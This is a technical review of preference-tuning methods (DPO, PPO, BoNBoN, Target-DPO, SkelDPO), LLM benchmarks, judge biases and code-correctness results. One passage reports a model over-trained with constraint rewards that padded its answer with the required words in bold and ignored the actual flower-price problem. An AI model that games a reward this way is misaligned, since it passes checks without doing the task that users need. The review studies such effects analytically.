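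The correction adjusts only for length. The AlpacaEval documentation warns that automated judges also favor lists and tend to give more weight to style than to factual accuracy. It advises against using the benchmark to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Other instruction-following benchmarks

Papers on preference tuning often report other instruction-following scores beside AlpacaEval's. Some come from a judge and some from a program:

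| Benchmark | Prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Judge compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Judge usually grades each answer alone | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard, version 0.1 | 500 | Judge compares the answer with GPT-4's, in both orders | Win rate, with or without style control |
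| IFEval | 541 | Program checks the constraints | Share of prompts or constraints satisfied |
| IFBench | 300 | Program checks harder constraints | Share of prompts or constraints satisfied |

MT-Bench covers eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and its second turn tests whether a model can handle a follow-up request. It distinguishes poorly between strong models because it has only 80 questions and its grades cluster near the top. Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose intervals did not overlap. These were 22.6% of the pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval's controlled win rate, and 87.4% on their own benchmark, Arena-Hard.

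Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from a pool of 200,000 that people had sent to Chatbot Arena. The pool was sorted into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy. Arena-Hard uses only highly rated prompts from highly rated topics, with two drawn from each of 250 topics. Most are technical problems, so Arena-Hard tests a narrower and more difficult range of requests than AlpacaEval does.

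The Arena-Hard judge first writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A heavy loss therefore lowers the score more than a narrow one. It judges every pair twice, with the answers swapped, giving 1,000 verdicts per model, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these into a win rate. Style control adds terms for answer length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detail, its win rate rose from 44.5% to 53.5% without style control but fell from 41.7% to 39.8% with it.

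### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval needs no judge because short programs can check whether a model followed its instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose 25 types of instruction that can be checked this way, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas or formatting the whole output as JSON. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more of these instructions. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of all instructions followed. GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level.

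Even these checks can go wrong. If a prompt asks for an email ending in an exact phrase and the model bolds the phrase, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer that is too long, because removing a line may bring it under the limit. The strict score, which makes no such allowances, is more common.

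Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models with as few as 2 billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval, and suspected that developers had trained them on the benchmark's 25 constraint types. For IFBench, they wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 previously unreleased prompts from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it.

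A program can check whether an answer satisfies a constraint, but not whether the rest of the answer is good. Pyatkin and colleagues further trained Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-tuned model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for satisfying constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. One over-trained model was given a word problem about flower prices, with a list of words to include and a minimum length. Its answer repeated the required words in bold and did not mention flowers.

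Adding a reward model's score to the training signal brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6%, with IFEval at 86.1%. "Instruction following" therefore covers two abilities that can move in opposite directions. IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows exact constraints, while AlpacaEval measures how much a judge likes the whole answer.

### Which benchmarks are still in use in 2026

Academic work on preference tuning still uses AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled win rate is the primary metric in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026), and the main external test in *AERO* (2026). *LSC-DPO* also uses MT-Bench. *AlphaToken* (2026) reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard.

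AlpacaEval scores are not always comparable. *Accelerating LLM Inference via Vector Index Based Output Embeddings* (2026) reports win rates of 45.9% to 49.1% for models with as few as 270 million parameters. GPT-5 Nano judged each model against the same model without the speed-up being tested. The scores therefore show that the speed-up reduced quality only slightly, not that such small models nearly match GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmarking toolkit EvalScope supports AlpacaEval but calculates only the raw win rate.

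*LSC-DPO* notes that OpenAI has retired gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged earlier Arena-Hard results, so nobody can repeat the original procedure. EvalScope lists the same version as its default judge for AlpacaEval. New scores on either benchmark may need a different judge, and any difference from older published scores could then come from the change of judge as well as the change of model.

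Most Arena-Hard users have switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this judge with version 2 of the benchmark, which has separate sets of hard and creative-writing prompts. *AERO* uses it with the original 500 prompts and treats the scores as comparable only within the study. After style control, the confidence intervals of the starting model and its tuned versions overlapped substantially.

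IFEval and IFBench often appear together, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). IFBench is the harder of the two, but its 300 prompts limit its precision. *ComplexIF* (2026) puts the 95% interval at about 5.6 points either way for a score near 45%. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, reports that in 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for leading models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks, which models carry out over many steps. Version 4.1.1 did not include IFBench, though the company still maintains a separate page of IFBench results.

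## Does preference tuning make models write more correct code?

Preference tuning sometimes raises HumanEval scores by a lot, but the largest gains seem to come mainly from teaching a model to answer in the format the test expects. Ordinary fine-tuning on good programs produces most of those gains. Models that already answer in that format usually gain or lose only a few problems. Sivapiran and Uddin provide the most direct comparison. They took five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had already trained to answer requests, and recorded scores before and after each stage of further training.

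### Pairs of passing and failing programs

Sivapiran and Uddin adapted SelfCodeAlign, a pipeline in which a model writes its own training data. The model picks out programming concepts from functions in a public collection of source code, writes instructions that involve them, and answers each instruction several times. The researchers used execution feedback to pair a random passing answer with a failing one, which produced 33,000 to 70,000 pairs for each of the five model families. They ran SFT on the passing answers from these pairs, then trained on the pairs with either DPO or BoNBoN.

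BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers, a scorer ranks them and the user receives only the top one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated how often the selected answer would beat one fresh answer from the same model. If there are no ties, each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the selected one with probability

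$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With $n=8$, the win rate is 89%. The KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for $n=8$. Gui and colleagues proved that almost no method can achieve a higher win rate at the same divergence.

The drawback is having to generate $n$ answers for every prompt. BoNBoN does this sampling during training instead, and trains on the best and worst of the $n$ answers. One part of its loss is SFT on the best answer. The other part compares the best answer with the worst, as DPO does, but aims for a particular gap between their log-ratios, calculated from $n$, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

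A test suite only separates passing programs from failing ones, so many answers tie and the formula above doesn't apply to code. Best-of-$n$ then succeeds whenever at least one of the $n$ programs passes, which is what pass@n measures. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) reported in *Code Llama* that Meta's CodeLlama-7B base model solved 33.5% of HumanEval with one attempt and 59.6% with ten. If training could make the model imitate best-of-10 perfectly, its pass@1 would rise by about 26 points. But best-of-$n$ uses each problem's own tests to select a program, while a tuned model has to write a working program without them.

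### HumanEval scores by starting point

The table converts Sivapiran and Uddin's HumanEval scores into problems solved, out of 164.

| Model | Version | Before | After SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 61 | 77 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction-tuned | 100 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Base | 118 | 119 | 121 | 123 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Instruction-tuned | 140 | 141 | 140 | 140 |
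| CodeLlama-7B | Base | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 67 | 61 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Base | 55 | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Instruction-tuned | 109 | 102 | 109 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Base | 76 | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Instruction-tuned | 118 | 121 | 120 | 114 |

Base Llama-3-8B rose from 37.2% to 47.0% after SFT and to 53.0% after DPO, solving 26 more problems in total. Its instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, solving eight fewer. After DPO, the base version still solved 13 fewer problems than the instruction-tuned version had at the start. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stayed at 85.4%.

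Llama's improvement is unusual among the base models. The other four together solved 254 problems before training and 252 after SFT and DPO. Llama is also the only model whose score changed by more than about 8 points, the minimum needed to distinguish a real change from sampling error by Wang's estimate.

These totals combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning. The effect of preference tuning alone is the change from the SFT column. With DPO, the five base models solved 15 more problems, ten of them in Llama, and the five instruction-tuned models solved four fewer. With BoNBoN, the base models solved 14 more and the instruction-tuned models 19 fewer. Each of these changes is out of 820 attempts, so even the loss of 19 is only 2.3 percentage points per model on average.

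The source of the training data may explain some of the losses. Sivapiran and Uddin list one set of preference pairs per model family and say that a base model wrote the answers. The instruction-tuned models may therefore have trained on programs weaker than those they could already write.

Percentages can make small changes look dramatic. Base CodeLlama-7B's score fell from 0.030 to 0.018, or from five solved problems to three. Sivapiran and Uddin describe this 40% loss as a catastrophic failure, but chance could easily produce a difference of two problems. The SFT model had solved only two problems, so by the same calculation DPO improved it by 50%.

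### Programming ability or answer format?

CodeLlama's starting score on HumanEval is itself suspicious. Sivapiran and Uddin measured 3.0% (five problems) for a base model that scored 33.5% (55 problems) in Rozière and colleagues' tests. For the instruction-tuned version they measured 39.0%, close to the published 34.8%. Instruction tuning therefore raised the score by about one point in the original tests and 36 points in Sivapiran and Uddin's. Yet the same base model solved 55.6% of MBPP in their study, slightly more than the instruction-tuned version did. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so a lack of programming ability is unlikely to explain the low HumanEval score.

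A mismatch between the model and the prompt is more likely. Sivapiran and Uddin scored the programs with EvalPlus, which uses different prompts for base models and chat models. By default, it treats a model as a chat model if it has a chat template, a stored format for conversations. A base model with such a template therefore gets a chat prompt that it never learned to answer. It is unclear whether this happened to CodeLlama, but the choice of prompt can change a score. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user JingyaoLi reported in *Can't reproduce the results on Humaneval* that the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-7B scored 22% and 25% with two ways of prompting it, compared with the published 35%.

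This weakens one of Sivapiran and Uddin's main conclusions, that a base model must score at least 10% before preference tuning can help it. CodeLlama is their clearest example of a model below that threshold. On MBPP, where it started well above the threshold, SFT raised its score from 55.6% to 60.8% and DPO did not change it further.

Some of base Llama-3-8B's gain probably comes from learning the format too. SFT alone accounted for 16 of the 26 extra problems, and if the model wrote its own training programs, as the pipeline intends, it could already produce code of that quality. Its MBPP score rose by only 6 points, from 63.0% to 69.0%, while its HumanEval score rose by 16. A general improvement in programming should have raised the two scores more evenly. The ten problems that DPO added after SFT are better evidence of more correct code, though DPO may also have taught the model more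 of the format. Adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt would help separate learning the format from writing better code, because the examples would show the format without any training.

### Judged code quality

Sivapiran and Uddin also measured qualities that unit tests miss, using a benchmark called CODAL. It has 500 problems, 100 for each of five qualities: instruction following, readability, efficiency and complexity, coding style, and explanation. An automated judge, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares each answer with a reference response and grades it out of 10.

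| CODAL average, instruction-tuned models | Before | After SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

Llama-3-8B gained 1.11 points with DPO. Its grade for instruction following rose from 3.72 to 5.39, and its grade for efficiency and complexity rose from 5.21 to 6.85. Sivapiran and Uddin trained the version that scored 6.53 on CODAL with prompts about the five qualities, and used a separate set of prompts about correctness for the version that fell to 56.1% on HumanEval. The two results therefore don't show a trade-off between correctness and the five qualities within a single model.

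Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that preference tuning improves code quality more consistently than correctness. But among the instruction-tuned models, only Llama clearly improved. The largest relative gain they report is 75%, for base CodeLlama-7B, which went from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Base Llama-3-8B averaged 0.03, so nearly all its answers got zero. Grades this low suggest that the base models rarely produced a usable answer.

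The judge is also imprecise. Sivapiran and Uddin compared its grades with a person's on 200 problems, using weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.38 when they counted grades within one point as agreement, and 0.64 when they allowed three points. Grades from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku matched the person's even less closely. Random errors largely cancel over 500 answers, so Llama's gain is probably not just noise. But averaging doesn't help if DPO taught the model a habit that raises this judge's grades without improving the code.

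### Penalizing only the faulty lines

A failing program is often almost right, but DPO penalizes the whole program. Wu, Li and colleagues developed Target-DPO, originally called IterPref, to penalize only the lines that need fixing (*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, 2025).

GPT-4o wrote programming tasks, solutions and tests. Failing solutions were then repaired in up to five rounds, using the error messages, and the share of passing programs rose from 36.7% to 67.5%. In each pair, the repaired program is the chosen answer and an earlier version is the rejected one. A line-by-line comparison identifies what changed between them. Filtering out trivial changes, such as edits to comments, left 59,000 pairs.

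Target-DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the rejected program's log-ratio with

$$\rho_{\text{masked}}(y_l) = \sum_{i\in F}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,\,y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x,\,y_{l,<i})}$$

where $y_{l,i}$ is token $i$ of the rejected program, $y_{l,<i}$ is everything before it, and $F$ is the set of tokens on the changed lines. The chosen program's log-ratio still covers every token.

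If two programs begin with the same ten lines, those lines contribute equally to both log-ratios in plain DPO and cancel out. Target-DPO removes them from the rejected side only, so the model can reduce its loss by making the shared lines more likely. The method therefore works partly like SFT on the chosen program. When Wu and colleagues also restricted the chosen side to changed lines, the model struggled to write complete programs.

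Plain DPO on these near-identical pairs lowered the HumanEval scores of both instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 114 problems, down from 124, and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat solved 130, down from 137. With Target-DPO, they solved 125 and 147. On BigCodeBench's completion tasks, Target-DPO raised their scores by 4 to 5 points, which is about 42 and 58 more of the 1,140 problems. Base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved far more on HumanEval, from 101 problems to 146.

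Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on only the preferred code from each pair, to see how much of its gain came from the comparison with faulty code. In the table below, the HumanEval and MBPP rows show the average of the scores on the original and stricter tests.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (%) | Before | SFT on rejected programs | SFT on chosen programs | Target-DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
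| HumanEval | 57.3 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| MBPP | 69.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| BigCodeBench, completion | 45.8 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| BigCodeBench, instruction | 40.2 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 43.1 |

SFT on the chosen programs produced 28 of the 30 points gained on HumanEval, and even SFT on the rejected programs produced 25. The rejected programs contain bugs, but GPT-4o wrote them in the right format, and most of their lines are fine. Wu and colleagues label the last column Target-DPO, but its scores match those of their variant with an extra SFT loss, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the preference signal.

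The extra gain over SFT on the chosen programs was 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about three problems, and was largest on BigCodeBench's instruction tasks, at 4 points, or about 46 problems. The BigCodeBench gain is better evidence that learning from faulty lines helps, because SFT had slightly lowered the score there. Target-DPO without the SFT term also raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 24.1% to 32.6%. Format alone probably can't explain that gain, although some of it may come from imitating GPT-4o. *Focused-DPO* (2025), another method that concentrates on error-prone parts of a program, also improved Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which had already gone through extensive SFT and DPO.

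### Preferring the structure of fast programs

In *SkelDPO*, Yu and Lyu (2026) trained models to write faster code using preferences between parts of programs as well as whole programs. For each of 2,880 problems, they timed correct solutions and compared the five fastest with the five slowest. They made a "skeleton" of the fast solutions by keeping the tokens that all five shared and masking the rest, then made one for the slow solutions in the same way. The loss gives 80% of its weight to DPO on complete programs and 20% to DPO on skeletons.

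The SkelDPO paper tested five models on Mercury, which has 256 problems from the programming site LeetCode, and ENAMEL, which has 142 problems from HumanEval. It mainly compared SkelDPO with CodeDPO, which uses only complete programs. Models tuned with SkelDPO solved 4 to 11 more problems on Mercury than those tuned with CodeDPO, and 2 to about 9 more on ENAMEL. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but all ten favour SkelDPO, which would rarely happen by chance.

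The improvement over the untuned models is much larger and harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 28.5% of Mercury before tuning and 63.3% after. SFT on fast programs alone reached 57.0%. The untuned model solved only 26.5% of ENAMEL. ENAMEL takes its problems from HumanEval, where Sivapiran and Uddin measured 85.4% for the same model. ENAMEL's tests are stricter about running time, but a gap that large again suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

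SkelDPO also had a higher speed score than CodeDPO, partly because it solved more problems. Mercury's speed measure ranks each program's running time against reference solutions and gives failed programs zero. Dividing the speed score by the share of problems solved gives a rough average for the successful programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, that average is 71% with SkelDPO and 74% with CodeDPO, and it is also lower with SkelDPO for two of the other four models. This doesn't prove that SkelDPO's programs are slower, because the two methods solved different sets of problems, but SkelDPO seems to have mostly improved correctness even though it was designed for speed.

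### When SFT is enough

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* that the value of DPO depends on whether anyone can verify the best answer. They illustrated likelihood displacement with three possible programs, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a single pair that prefers the first to the second. Training can reduce the DPO loss to zero by changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the preferred program less likely than before. SFT reaches zero loss only when the first program has a probability of 1.

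If the first program passes every test, moving probability to the third gains nothing and may do harm. But if the aim is speed, the third might be faster than anything in the data. Yin and colleagues therefore predicted that SFT would be enough for correctness and that adding DPO would help with qualities such as speed, where a better solution may always exist.

The test used APPS, a collection of programming problems from contests and other sources. The correctness data consisted of 3,868 pairs, drawn from human solutions and programs written by larger models. The table shows how many of 500 held-out problems each model solved at least once in five attempts.

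| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 31 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43 | 48 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 47 | 74 | 55 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 89 | 110 | 93 | 110 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 80 | 110 | 91 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 104 | 135 | 127 | 129 |

SFT alone did best or tied for best with every model. Adding DPO afterwards reduced the number of problems solved by 1 to 12 in five cases and made no difference in the sixth. SFT raised the share of secure answers to between 84% and 90%, and DPO then raised or lowered it by less than one percentage point.

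These experiments ran DPO on pairs from other models and people, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with using the model's own outputs. They also don't show whether reinforcement learning would do better, as PPO did in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

The results gave less support to the prediction about speed. Yin and colleagues counted the problems for which at least one of five programs was both correct and faster than the APPS reference solution. Adding DPO after SFT raised this count by one or two for four of the models, but lowered it by one for Llama and by 13 for Magicoder. Among the programs that passed their tests, the share that ran faster than the reference rose for five of the six models. For Magicoder, this share rose from 83.7% to 85.3%, even though the number of problems with a fast, correct solution fell from 105 to 92.

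## Why has DPO sometimes failed on code where PPO succeeded?

DPO seems to have failed on code mainly because it trained the model on fixed pairs of programs, while PPO trained it on test results for new programs it kept generating. The dispute began in 2024, when Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models on competitive programming problems. Their 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests benchmark after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 0% after DPO.

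For each CodeContests problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The evaluator ran them on the example tests in the problem description and submitted ten to the hidden tests. A score of zero means no submitted program solved its problem. After one pass through the preference data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless snippets.

Xu and colleagues also used APPS, which sorts its problems into three levels of difficulty. On APPS, they counted a problem as solved if any of five programs passed.

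| Problems solved (%) | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS interview, 34B | 10.1 | – | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| APPS competition, 34B | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |

Iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on new answers from the model, scored below SFT at every model size and level. PPO did not beat SFT at 7 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. One possible reason is that a weaker model writes fewer working programs for PPO to reinforce.

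### A counterexample with three answers

Xu and colleagues' example of how DPO can go wrong has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one training pair, in which A beats B. It resembles Yin and colleagues' three programs, except that the reference model never gives C.

| Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
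| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the tuned model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss for this pair is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, and C doesn't appear in it. A model can therefore minimise the loss while giving C 90% of the probability, even though the data contain no evidence that C is good.

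PPO cannot produce that result if the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, because its KL penalty would include $\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite. Real language models give nearly every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is finite. Suppose C starts at 0.001 and A at 0.4995, with $\beta = 0.1$. The model that maximises the penalised reward would make C as likely as A if C's reward were 0.62 higher than A's. A reward model trained on the single pair has no information about C, so it could make an error of that size.

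In the coding experiments, PPO's reward came from test results instead of a learned reward model. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so a broken program earned nothing, however unusual it was. The use of test results probably explains PPO's success on code better than the KL penalty in the counterexample does.

The example shows that a bad model can have a minimal DPO loss, but not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, only some of which appeared in the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept their probabilities low.

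### When the chosen program becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement may also have contributed. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The catastrophic kind is a particular risk for code, because a small change can break a working program.

Pairs of programs may be especially prone to displacement because a passing and a failing attempt at the same problem often share most of their lines. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the two answers as an important cause. It also found that the average probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell on test data, so the problem isn't confined to the training pairs.

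*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) draws attention to the code after a bug. Lines that the chosen and rejected programs share after the bug don't cancel out in the DPO loss the way a shared beginning does, because they follow different code and so have different probabilities. DPO can then penalize correct lines in the rejected program just because they come after a mistake. It would take many pairs to teach the model which lines were wrong.

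The DPO loss also doesn't directly raise the probability of good programs that are missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes this point about answers in general. If the chosen program loses probability, that probability won't necessarily go to another working program.

The meaningless snippets in Xu and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, but confirming it would require tracking the probabilities of the chosen programs during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives displacement as a possible reason why methods that generate new answers can outperform DPO, but says its exact effect is not well known.

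Xu and colleagues showed that DPO is sensitive to the model it starts from. With the pretrained CodeLlama-13B as its reference model, DPO solved 0.24% of APPS. With the SFT version, whose programs were closer to those in the preference data, it solved 12.8%. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively, so it depended much less on the starting point.

### What made PPO work

PPO failed too in its first version. Xu and colleagues started with batches of 64 programs and added three changes one at a time:

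| Problems solved by the 34B model (%) | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Plus advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Plus large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Plus a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

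Advantage normalization subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps updates at a similar scale even if rewards vary a lot between batches. It had the largest effect on introductory problems, but only brought PPO back to about the level of SFT. The gain over SFT came from the other two changes.

Larger batches make each update less dependent on whether a few programs happen to pass. If 4% of a model's programs pass, a batch of 64 contains two or three passing programs on average, and about 7% of batches contain none. A batch of 512, the size that Xu and colleagues settled on, contains about 20 on average.

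The third change replaces the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average. After each update, the training program moves the reference model's parameters a small step towards those of the model in training:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. The penalty then discourages sudden changes but lets the model move a long way from the SFT version over time. This loosens the very constraint that prevents PPO from choosing C in the counterexample, yet it improved the results.

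Without the penalty, PPO still lost most of its gain over the SFT model, but it did not collapse as DPO had on CodeContests. Averaged over all APPS problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.1% with PPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and 13.0% with PPO and no penalty. The SFT model averaged about 12.7% over the same problems, calculated from its scores at the three levels.

### An uneven comparison

PPO and DPO differed in their training data and number of passes, as well as in their loss functions. PPO made 16 passes over the problems, and every program the model wrote during training received a test result. On CodeContests, DPO made one pass over correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so its training included no test results for the programs the model was starting to write.

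Iterative DPO on APPS was closer to PPO, but it had only five programs per problem to learn from. If all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen program. This was probably common for hard problems, since all five programs from the 34-billion-parameter SFT model failed on 96% of the competition-level test problems. Many pairs may therefore have matched a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed programs, so DPO could have learned differences in style as well as correctness.

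PPO also received more tuning. Xu and colleagues developed the three improvements to PPO on these benchmarks and used validation problems to select the best version of the model. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and, on APPS, several values of $\beta$. They limited DPO to one pass because it was already making the model worse, so more training would probably not have helped. Outside coding, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that longer DPO training lowered performance.

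The results are therefore good evidence that PPO using test results on newly generated programs works better than DPO using a few fixed pairs. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the loss function and how much from the data.

### DPO on a model's own programs

In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can improve code when the pairs come from the model's own answers. They collected programming problems with tests from the internet, had each model write eight answers per problem, and randomly picked one passing and one failing answer, which gave about 3,000 pairs. To test whether the source of the pairs mattered, they also trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pairs and vice versa.

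| Pass@1 (%) | Before | SFT on passing programs | Off-policy DPO | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, HumanEval | 82.9 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, HumanEval+ | 77.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, MBPP | 78.3 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval | 76.8 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 70.7 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
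| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MBPP | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 76.5 |

On-policy DPO raised CodeQwen's HumanEval score from 82.9% to 87.8% (136 to 144 problems solved), while off-policy DPO raised it to 86.0% (141 problems). The eight-problem gain and the three-problem difference between the methods are both too small to be convincing alone. But on-policy DPO scored higher than off-policy DPO on every benchmark for both CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder, and off-policy DPO lowered DeepSeek-Coder's scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP.

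SFT on the passing programs didn't raise any of these scores, so the DPO gains probably came from the comparison with failing programs. For base models, by contrast, SFT could reproduce most of the large gains. The off-policy results also show that pairs from another model don't necessarily cause a collapse. But these pairs came from models of similar size and had reliable test labels, and HumanEval problems are much easier than CodeContests problems.

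Miao and colleagues argue that DPO is better suited to code than PPO. A typical PPO reward gives every program that fails to compile the same score, whether it contains one error or many. They give two examples in which a DPO-tuned model's log-ratios differed between two wrong programs that would receive equal rewards. However, they didn't run PPO, so their results support using DPO for code but don't show that it works better than PPO.

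### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, with both methods on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts, so neither method received extra labels or test results. PPO still had the advantage of learning from new answers the model generated during training.

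PPO's coding scores were 2.9 points higher than DPO's on average across five datasets. The coding score combines HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with ten attempts per problem. The SFT model scored 45.1%, and PPO improved on that with every dataset, by an average of 1.3 points. DPO scored below the SFT model with three of the five datasets and averaged 1.6 points lower, so more than half of the gap between PPO and DPO came from DPO reducing the SFT model's score.

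On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, PPO's win rate was on average 3.4 points higher than DPO's, but the two methods differed by only 0.1 points in the wider instruction-following category, which also included the first AlpacaEval and IFEval. Across all the abilities tested, PPO led by 0.7 points. A PPO run on one dataset took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

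Ivison and colleagues' PPO worked with batches of 64, while Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO did worse than SFT at that batch size. The difference may be that Ivison and colleagues normalized advantages. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, that step alone recovered most of the lost performance.

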